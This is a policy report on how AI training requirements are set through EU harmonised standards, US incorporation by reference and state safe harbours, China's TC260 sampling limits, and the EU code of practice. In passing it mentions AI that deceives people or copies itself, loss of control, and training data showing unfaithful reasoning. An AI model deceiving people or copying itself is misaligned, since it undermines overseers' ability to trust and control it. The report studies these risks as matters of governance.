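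EN 18286 is therefore a management rule, and it depends unusually heavily on requirements set elsewhere. The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, also counts customers' expectations. A provider can build the whole system that EN 18286 describes and still have to work out for itself what counts as adequate training data. Until the remaining harmonised standards are available, most providers will have to use other standards or their own solutions to comply.

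### Late standards and postponed duties

When CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026, it was the only finished standard in the set. They still described the standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity as future additions, and they had not published the one on datasets. The risk-management standard, prEN 18228, was a working draft in October 2025, but the draft of EN 18286 already used its definitions of risk, harm and severity.

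Outsiders cannot easily follow progress between the public steps. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers to their national standards bodies.

The delays go back several years. CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024 that they were well behind on the original request. The new request of 23 June 2025 gave them ten weeks, until 31 August, and they missed that deadline too.

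#### The decision to allow skipping the vote

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard could also skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well.

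Skipping the vote would mean that JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group found a serious gap in the rules on training data, the standard could still be published without a fix. The small drafting group also takes influence away from the regular working groups, which receive its drafts "for information and final comments". The enquiry remains open to all stakeholders, as CEN and CENELEC point out, but it is worth less to those who take part if their comments cannot change the current text.

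EN 18286 went to a formal vote, so JTC 21 had a chance to revise it after the enquiry. Skipping the formal vote matters more for the remaining standards, which contain more of the technical content.

#### The postponement

The delays also led the EU to change the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, adopted on 8 July 2026, lists the late standards and delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment among the reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

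The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI safety components in regulated products apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027 (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Raposo considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they give the EU more time but leave the main problems in place.

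Legally, the duties did not depend on the standards. The draft of EN 18286 notes that the essential requirements are written so that firms can assess conformity "even in the absence of harmonized standards". But the EU's legislators decided that firms should not have to comply without more help. As a result, a standards committee with no power over the Act affected when parts of it would apply. A firm that disliked the coming duties would have had a reason to welcome slow drafting. The Commission attributes the slow drafting to the subject being technically complex and new.

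The committee is working under a Commission request that expires on 28 February 2027, about nine months before the duties begin in December. If important drafts are still unfinished when the request expires, the Commission will presumably have to extend it, as it did in 2025.

#### Common specifications

If the standards are not delivered or prove inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which would let it write technical requirements itself, including ones about training. Like harmonised standards, common specifications carry a presumption of conformity, but they are harder to ignore because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

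The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications and might instead issue guidance to fill the gaps. Its stated reason was that standardisation combines technical knowledge with a consensus of industry and society. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. Writing specifications on several subjects in the time left would also be difficult, because the Commission would need enough experts of its own.

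#### A rule that did not wait for a standard

The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also created the ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material. The preamble lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

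The legislature thus named two training techniques but made neither compulsory. The ban took effect a little over four months after the regulation appeared in the Official Journal, and providers had to judge for themselves whether their safeguards were good enough. The postponement spared providers of high-risk systems from much the same position. The legislature probably treated the two cases differently because the banned outcome is fairly easy to describe and few people would defend it, whereas "appropriate" accuracy in a hiring tool is less clear and less widely agreed.

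### Objections to the process

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that had been investigating AI standardisation, complained to the Ombudsman. It argued that standards with legal effects on fundamental rights should meet the same requirements for openness and accountability as other EU law. It also objected that large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see who was taking part.

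#### Private bodies and public values

Some technical choices in a standard are also choices about whom the system may harm. For example, the draft of EN 18286 borrows a definition under which the severity of a risk to fundamental rights depends partly on how many people it affects, whether the harm is reversible, and whether those affected are under 18. The definition does not rank these factors, so a company has to decide for itself whether a minor harm to many adults is worse than a lasting harm to a few children.

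For EN 18286, the committee chose the factors but left much of the judgement to the provider, so the objection that a private committee settles such questions is only partly right. The draft's procedure for consulting interested parties about fundamental rights is in an informative annex, which gives guidance instead of requirements. More prescriptive standards, with minimum figures, would shift these decisions from the provider to the committee.

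The Commission replies that the legislature sets the essential requirements, that its own staff review each standard, and that the Parliament and member states can object. These checks work well when a standard contradicts the Act, but much less well when an article is so vague that very different standards could satisfy it. In those cases the committee has the most freedom to decide a question of values.

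The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has strengthened the Commission's responsibility for checking standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed stone under a building in Dublin, the court held that a harmonised standard with a published reference forms part of EU law, and that the court could therefore interpret it. It also relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations' work. Afterwards the Commission revised its template for requesting standards, wrote guidance for its officials on checking them, and moved citations of standards to the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. The Commission accepts responsibility for whether a standard complies with the law, but not for its technical content.

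The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the decision of 25 November 2026, found no maladministration. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards meaningfully. But EN 18286, the only AI Act standard known to have been cited by then, contains relatively few of the choices that worry critics, so the standards on data and accuracy will be a harder test of that review.

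#### Industry's weight in the committee

The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire to rebut the charge that industry dominates JTC 21. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission acknowledges that it has no official statistics and that the list of members does not show their employers.

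The "independents" may include consultants who work for technology companies, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for consultants to disclose their clients. Without that information, the figure of more than half does not resolve the complaint. A count of experts also does not show who has time to write text and attend every meeting.

Other groups' participation is better documented. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286 and that is drafting the risk-management standard. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. ECOS, which represents environmental groups, appears mainly to monitor the work. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year on average and ETUC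 about €366,000, but these sums have to cover standardisation in every field, not just AI.

The Commission argues that industry needs a central role because it has the expertise and will use the standards. It also rejects extending the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standard-setting, since they would exclude companies that provide AI systems. This is a reasonable answer to the proposal for strict conflict rules, but it does not justify keeping affiliations secret, because experts could disclose their employers and clients and still take part. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

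#### Paid access and closed meetings

CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, so firms have traditionally had to pay to read documents that help them comply with the law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of several harmonised standards. The Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed the reasons for refusing.

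The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it, and it cited EN 18286 in October 2026. Anyone should therefore be able to request a copy, but this is slower than downloading a law from a public website.

The harder dispute is over access to drafts, minutes and lists of participants. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct bars participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 judgment does not require it to release drafts or minutes. It also says disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Anjinho replied in April 2026 that the court had not decided whether an overriding public interest might justify releasing such documents (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European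 Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

Anjinho's reading seems more accurate. The judgment neither grants nor rules out a right to the minutes. Access after citation also comes too late for someone who wants to know why the committee removed a requirement on training data, because that person would need the earlier drafts and the discussion of them.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, published the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Anjinho asked the Commission to use the means at its disposal to encourage the standards organisations to be more open, and included suggestions that the Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to follow. The Commission regards the organisations' internal rules as a matter for them, although it could probably attach conditions to its requests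 and funding.

### The proposal for a new standardisation regulation

In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the general law on European standards. The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal sets clearer deadlines for standards the Commission requests and clarifies when it can fall back on common specifications.

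EN 18286 took nearly three years and five months from the first request to citation, which was already faster than the proposed average of four years. Measured from the creation of JTC 21, it took more than five years. Four years would still be very slow for a training technique. At that pace, a standard requested in December 2026 would arrive around the end of 2030, whereas token-level filtering improved on document filtering within about half a year.

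Other parts of the proposal may therefore matter more. Firms could use interim documents to help show conformity while the full standard was being prepared. The Commission could make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, and other standards organisations could contribute where the work was urgent or highly specialised. This might allow the EU to use a sound test for filtered training data that a research group or industry body had already written. The proposal's conditions and safeguards for outside specifications would need to be strict, because otherwise a few large developers could write the rules for themselves more easily than they can in JTC 21.

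The proposal also responds to some objections about access. It would create free repositories of standards developed under EU law, impose new transparency duties, and require the standards organisations to ensure effective participation by smaller firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. Faster standard-setting might also help some of these groups, since the Commission's evaluation found that long procedures and the cost of taking part were among their main difficulties. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still approve the proposal, so JTC 21 will probably have to finish most of the current AI standards under the existing rules.

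## Standards given force by other laws in the United States and China

The EU commissions harmonised standards to support a particular law. US legislators and agencies more often cite a document that a standards body or NIST wrote for voluntary use, and its legal force depends on how the law or regulation refers to it. A federal regulation can require firms to follow a standard, while a state law may simply give legal protection to firms that do. In China, a state committee writes standards to support a regulation, and officials use them to decide whether a company may launch an AI service.

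### The federal preference for private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, in both regulation and purchasing, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. Circular A-119 (OMB, 2016) sets out how agencies should do this. An agency that uses a government-only standard instead must report its reasons to OMB through NIST.

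To qualify as a consensus standard, a standard must come from a process that is open to interested parties, that no single interest dominates, and that includes due process and appeals. The participants must reach general agreement but need not be unanimous. An agency can reject a qualifying standard as impractical if, for example, it would be less useful than another one. If no suitable consensus standard exists, the agency may use a document from elsewhere or write its own. For example, an agency that wanted developers to filter their training data could adopt a research group's test. But if a standards body is likely to finish a suitable standard in time, the agency should join or follow that work instead of starting its own.

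OMB leaves the agency to decide how much risk is acceptable. It also expects agencies to scrutinise standards for measurement and testing less closely than standards that rest on less objective judgements. This suggests that, for data filtering, a standards body could sensibly define how to measure the hazardous text that remains, while the agency sets the maximum. A public authority would then make a choice that critics of the European process do not want left to a private committee.

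An agency's power to regulate AI training has to come from a separate statute. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025), a survey that ended in October 2025, found no federal law or regulation that applied to systems such as large language models. The procedure for making a training standard binding has existed for decades, but at that point there was no federal AI regulation to use it in.

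### Incorporation by reference

A US federal agency makes a standard binding by naming it in a regulation. According to the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, the agency must use the words "incorporated by reference", give the standard's date and edition, tell readers that the publication is a requirement, and explain where they can get a copy. The Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, must approve the reference.

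A standard incorporated by reference into a regulation has the same force as the rest of the regulation, but not every provision of the standard necessarily becomes binding. J. J. Keller's *Incorporation by reference* (2024) reproduces the rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, which adopts only provisions with mandatory wording such as "shall". Under a rule like OSHA's, incorporating a document that said developers "should" filter their data would not require them to do so. An agency that wanted to use a voluntary AI framework this way might have to rewrite much of it as requirements.

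#### Why editions age

The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits each incorporation by reference to the approved edition of a standard, without later revisions. This stops a private organisation from changing federal law by revising its document, but it leaves regulations citing old editions. In one update to its rules on safety signs, OSHA added standards from 2006 and 2011 but still let employers use the 1967 and 1968 editions instead.

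OMB asks agencies to review incorporated standards only every three to five years. Using an old edition of a standard for warning signs probably does little harm, but the age of an AI training standard could matter within months, as the quick advance from document filtering to token filtering suggests.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, studied how they keep references to standards up to date. Updating a reference can require a new and costly round of public notice and comment. Some agencies therefore formally declare a newer edition equivalent to the old one, or choose not to penalise firms that follow it. For uncontroversial updates, an agency can use a faster procedure called direct final rulemaking. In 2011, ACUS recommended that Congress let outsiders petition for an update, with a shorter procedure if the agency agreed.

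An agency can excuse a developer for using a better filter than the one a regulation names, but it cannot punish another developer for keeping the named filter. The OSHA rule reproduced by FindLaw requires the agency to publish a document in the Federal Register before it can enforce a different edition of a standard. A stricter training requirement would therefore need a formal update to the regulation, even if every expert agreed on it.

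#### Access to the text

Many incorporated standards are copyrighted. ACUS considers reasonable access perhaps the greatest challenge of incorporation, and suggests that agencies negotiate for free read-only copies. OMB asks agencies to consider the cost to readers, but lack of free access alone does not rule out a standard, so a small developer could have to pay to read the rules it is legally required to follow.

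NIST's publications avoid that problem because they are free, but they can lose their force quickly if it rests on an executive instruction. On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the purchasing memoranda that had required software suppliers to attest to secure development practices (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026).

### State safe harbours

The NIST AI risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are management documents, so following one would not commit a developer to a particular filter or training method. A state can encourage firms to follow them by creating a legal duty and making it easier for firms that do so to defend themselves against claims that they breached it. The incentive depends on how much liability a firm would otherwise face.

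#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given companies a strong incentive to follow the NIST framework. It required companies that used AI for important decisions about consumers to take "reasonable care", which they could demonstrate with a risk management programme consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

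The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the replacement's effective date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

The law replacing Colorado's 2024 AI act drops the duty of care and the obligation to run a risk management programme (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). In place of the old defences, it gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after notice from the attorney general (Byte Back, 2026). IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reports that the new duties include disclosing categories of training data. A company that adopted the NIST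 framework to prepare for the 2024 act therefore lost the legal benefit it expected, although NIST had not withdrawn the framework.

#### Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, 2025). It prohibits, among other things, developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. A violation that cannot be corrected carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

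Law firms differ on the legal effect of following NIST's framework under the Texas AI law. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* treats substantial compliance with the framework as a defence in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition for using another defence, which protects a company that discovers its own violation.

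The second reading fits the statute better. A company is not liable if it discovers a violation through outside feedback, testing, state guidelines or "an internal review process", and the NIST condition applies only to the internal review. A developer whose red team (staff who attack the system to find its faults) discovers the violation can therefore use this defence without following any framework. The clause would probably not protect a developer that follows NIST perfectly but learns of the violation only when the attorney general sues.

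The Texas provision does avoid relying on an outdated edition, because it refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework. If NIST added advice on filtering training data, that advice would become part of the Texas defence without a vote of the legislature. The drawback is that a federal agency can change the terms of a state defence. The act also does not specify how closely a company must follow the profile to comply "substantially".

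Companies may instead use another "nationally or internationally recognized" risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001, as an international standard, probably qualifies.

Even so, the Texas act gives developers little reason to change how they train models. Most of its prohibitions depend on intent, the law presumes that companies used reasonable care, and the attorney general must give them 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

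### Chinese limits on training data

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other authorities issued interim measures on generative AI services. The state's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, then wrote detailed requirements to support them. It released a draft in October 2023 and the final technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in February 2024. The document directs companies to assess their services against its requirements and submit the results when they file with the authorities.

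The document became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so it is nominally voluntary.

| What is checked | Minimum sample | Limit | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | None given | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Main text |
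| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable | Reference appendix |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Reference appendix |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | Limit in main text, sample in appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | Reference appendix |
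| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | Reference appendix |

A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. The 5% limit covers 29 categories of content, including inciting subversion of state power, pornography, age discrimination and copyright infringement. The standard also requires developers to filter all training data before use, even when a source is within the limit.

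The numbers hardly changed between TC260-003 in 2024 and the national standard in 2025, but the sample sizes and pass rates for training data moved from requirements to an appendix "for reference". The 5% limit on sources and the 90% limit on answers are in the main text of the national standard, which also applies the human check separately to text, images, audio and video.

TC260 had also told companies to watch for long-term risks, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, and for the use of AI to create biological or chemical weapons. The national standard omits that passage. None of its categories specifically covers material about such weapons, although some broad ones, such as endangering national security, might include it.

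#### What a sample of 4,000 can show

At a pass rate of 96%, an assessor who reads 4,000 items can find up to 160 unacceptable ones before the data fails. The standard error, the typical gap between the share in a random sample and the share in the whole collection, is:

√(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.0031, or about 0.3 percentage points

If the assessor finds exactly 160 unacceptable items, their true share of the collection is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%. A collection with 3.5% unacceptable items would pass about 96% of the time. One with 4.5% would pass about 7% of the time, and one with 5% would almost never pass. The precision barely depends on the size of the collection as long as it is large, so a few people can check a collection of billions of documents this way.

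The limit on individual sources is less reliable because the standard sets no sample size for it. If a developer checked 100 items from a website where 8% of the content was unacceptable, it would find five or fewer unacceptable items about 18% of the time and could then use the site. Under the appendix, assessors review at least 10% of the developer's records of these checks. This review would reveal missing records but might not reveal that samples were too small.

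The human check is better evidence than the software check, even though it covers only a tiny fraction of the data and has a lower threshold than the software check's 98%. A developer that had filtered its data with the same software would pass the software check almost automatically, because the filter would already have removed everything the check could find.

The standard specifies the calculation much more precisely than it defines a failure, so human judgement also introduces error. Reviewers must decide whether a text harms the national image or violates business ethics, and they may easily disagree about more than 0.3% of the items.

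The limits also work better for common kinds of content than for rare ones. A collection of a billion documents could contain 40 million unacceptable ones and still meet the 96% rate, so leaving in all the hazardous documents from the earlier filtering example would not by itself make the data fail.

#### Tests of the finished model

The 90% limit on answers may influence training more than the data limits do. The standard defines a model's output as what the model produces before any further processing. A company therefore cannot meet the limit by adding a separate filter that blocks bad answers, though such a filter could satisfy many of the behavioural rules described earlier. The model itself has to meet the limit, and the standard suggests fine-tuning on labelled safety data as one way to achieve this.

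The two sets of 300 questions also keep a company from passing by training its model to refuse every political question. Such a model would fail because the questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The company has to train the model to distinguish these from the questions it should refuse.

TC260 let companies do the assessment themselves, using questions they had written, which is the weak point. The national standard keeps the instructions for building question banks and also recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model. If the training and test questions overlap, a high score may mean only that the model has learned the expected answers.

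#### How a recommended standard binds

GB/T 45654-2025 has force because officials use it in the filing procedure to decide whether services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people may launch. The standard is aimed mainly at these services and is expressly intended to support the authorities' work on filing, registration and testing. A company that ignores it risks losing access to the public market. A foreign developer that offers nothing to the public in China has no such reason to follow it.

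TC260-003 left some room for negotiation. A company could report that it did not meet a requirement, explain why, and show that another measure was equally safe. It could also describe its plan to comply later. The people in three responsible roles, including the company's legal representative, had to sign an in-house assessment, although one person could fill two of the roles. The document allowed an assessment to conclude that a company had "partially met" the requirements, but did not specify whether the service could then launch.

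Little is known about how strictly officials apply the numbers. In a note published with its May 2026 translation of the standard, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, doubted that the stricter measures are enforceable, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models. This judgement is based on incentives, not on data about rejected filings. The move of several limits into a reference appendix would make leniency easier, but it does not prove that officials are lenient.

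### Speed, precision and openness

China was the fastest. TC260 finished its technical document less than eight months after the interim measures, whereas EN 18286 took more than three years. The national standard followed about 14 months after the technical document, so companies had numerical limits to work with while it was being prepared. A US agency could also move quickly if a suitable standard already existed, but it can impose that standard on developers only if a statute lets it regulate.

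Chinese developers also get more precise instructions than US developers, who must judge whether they "substantially comply" with a NIST profile. A Chinese company can calculate whether 170 failures in 4,000 items are too many. The drawback is that the authorities may enforce a number that measures the wrong thing. For weapons-related data, a US agency would do better to write a filtering test for rare hazards than to copy the Chinese sample, even if the work took longer.

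The Chinese standard is free online and lists the organisations and main individuals who drafted it, which is more than the public can learn about the European committee. The listed organisations are companies, universities and state bodies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list includes no consumer or civil-society group.

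The US rules on consensus standards require meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, and an agency that incorporates such a standard must normally invite public comment. State safe harbours avoid most of these requirements. Texas legislators approved the reference to NIST's profile, but they will not vote on what NIST puts in the next version.

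## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then, according to the Future of Life Institute. When the duties began, the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard on them, and the duties themselves are broad. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but it does not specify any training technique. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice, which experts could write in months because it did not have to go through CEN and CENELEC.

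### Who wrote it and what changed

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the work, who produced three drafts before the final version, according to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs for the safety and security chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and reports that nearly 1,000 developers, academics, national authorities and other stakeholders contributed. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and 23 days before the duties began.

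The chairs published their drafts, so outsiders can follow a requirement from one version to the next, which they cannot do with JTC 21's work. The clearest change affecting training concerned third-party datasets. Under the second draft, signatories would have made reasonable efforts to check that these datasets complied with copyright law, including due diligence before signing a contract. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the third draft reduced this to seeking "adequate information" on whether the supplier's web crawlers had obeyed robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website these automated programs should not visit. The final chapter has no measure on third-party datasets.

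The drafters faced opposing criticism of the third draft's approach to copyright. Communia's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) criticised it for dealing mostly with crawled data, while the think tank Bruegel (2025) found it "unnecessarily restrictive".

### Who signed, and what the others must show

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but all the large companies Euronews named in 2025 were still on the list.

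Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the code, and neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, is on the list of signatories. Several companies known for publishing model weights are therefore missing from the list, and safeguards built in during training matter most for models released that way.

A provider that does not sign the code must show by "other adequate means" that it complies with the Act. The European Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the provider works. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the code.

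Meta can reject the code but may still have to compare its own practices with it. The Act requires non-signatories only to comply with the Act itself. But Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, infers from the first information requests that officials expect providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

### The parts that reach training

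#### Collecting data

The copyright chapter, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, contains the code's most specific rules on training data. A signatory's crawlers may not bypass paywalls or similar barriers. They must skip websites that European courts or public authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers of copyright. They must also obey robots.txt as specified by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

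The robots.txt commitment is a prescriptive rule, since it names the protocol. It extends to any later version that the IETF shows to be workable for AI developers and content providers, whereas a US regulation that incorporated the protocol by reference would cover only one edition. The code can also bind signatories to new ways of refusing AI training without being replaced. Signatories must respect other machine-readable opt-outs if a European or international standards organisation has adopted them. A format that no such organisation has adopted can also count if it is state-of-the-art, rightsholders use it widely, and the parties have generally agreed on it in talks at EU level.

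The crawling rules cover only crawlers that a signatory runs or that others run on its behalf. They do not cover a developer that downloads a ready-made dataset, although copyright law still applies.

#### Documenting the training

Signatories to the transparency chapter record how they trained each model. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* sets out the items, several of which concern training directly:

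| Item | What the provider records | Suggested length | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | Main stages, techniques and what the model is designed to optimise for | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Decision rationale | How and why the provider made key design choices | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data curation | How the provider cleaned and processed the data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
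| Unsuitable data sources | Any methods for detecting them | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Training compute | The number of operations, measured or estimated | None | AI Office (two significant figures), national authorities (order of magnitude) |

The form is a disclosure rule and does not require filtering. The item on unsuitable sources covers methods the provider used, "if any", so a provider that used none can complete the form by saying so. Its examples include child sexual abuse material and unlawfully processed personal data, but not material on weapons. Four hundred words are enough to describe a filter, but probably not to give the keywords, thresholds and error rates that an assessor would need.

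The AI Office sees the form only if it requests it and states the purpose, though it can also ask for additional information. The *Transparency Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute copied from the code, requires signatories to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. The Act itself requires a separate public summary of the training data.

#### Reducing systemic risk

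The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to write a framework for managing these risks. The signatory defines tiers of risk, evaluates the model, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict the model's release, and then reassess the risks.

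Safeguards must be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough, given how the company releases the model, against attacks such as fine-tuning. This could make data filtering hard to avoid for some developers, even though it is only one of eight examples. A company that wanted to publish the weights of a model that could otherwise help with biological weapons would need a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering lasted much longer than the alternatives.

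The code's own example of filtering is removing data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies than on knowledge.

Before releasing a model, the signatory sends the AI Office a report that must describe all the safety mitigations, explain how they meet the test of appropriateness, and state their limitations. A signatory that filters its data has to report this, and one that does not has to explain why its other safeguards are enough.

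### How a new technique can enter without an amendment

If new studies showed that token-level filtering works on the largest models, the AI Office could come to expect the technique without any change to the code of practice.

The code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond the best practice that providers already accept. The Commission's request for harmonised standards used a less demanding definition. Under one of the code's recitals, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

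Signatories must keep their frameworks state-of-the-art and reassess them at least every 12 months after releasing a model. A signatory would have to record why it chose its filtering technique, whether it adopted token-level filtering or relied on an older filter. The AI Office can request these justifications and compare them. As more companies adopted token-level filtering, the others would find their choices harder to defend.

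Signatories still have some room to resist adopting a new training technique. Their model evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", but their safety mitigations need only be appropriate, and under the glossary best practice can count as appropriate. The pressure to adopt a new technique therefore comes mainly from the recital and from how the AI Office interprets it.

#### Interpretation by the AI Office

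Signatories agree to interpret the safety chapter in light of its purpose and in line with AI Office guidance. They also use a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to apply the code consistently.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, is an example of how interpretation adds detail to the code. It concerns Commitment 8, on who at a company manages systemic risk. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and tells companies to allocate them in a way that suits their structure. The report analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and derives implementation priorities and a detailed checklist.

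The checklist is a set of recommendations, so a company that departs from it does not automatically break the code. But the checklist gives officials specific questions to ask. Data filtering is currently an optional example. A similar report on safety mitigations could make companies feel obliged to adopt it or explain why they haven't.

#### Formal revision

The European Commission has promised that the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. Signatories would then be invited to sign the new text, and a company that disliked a new training requirement could decline. In a statement published with the safety chapter, the chairs also recommended allowing emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. Without such updates, guidance will usually be a faster way to add a technique than a new text, and harder for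 a signatory to refuse.

### Does the code let firms choose their own tests?

Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The risk tiers for these must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which helps officials judge whether the evaluation was serious.

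The company still sets the thresholds and decides how much risk is acceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) objects that the code gives too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system. When a requirement is vague, a company can more easily meet it with a lenient test.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through 12 revisions of safety frameworks that companies publish and control. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% on a more lenient count. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the documents independently. Even so, the results suggest that a company can loosen a threshold without most readers noticing.

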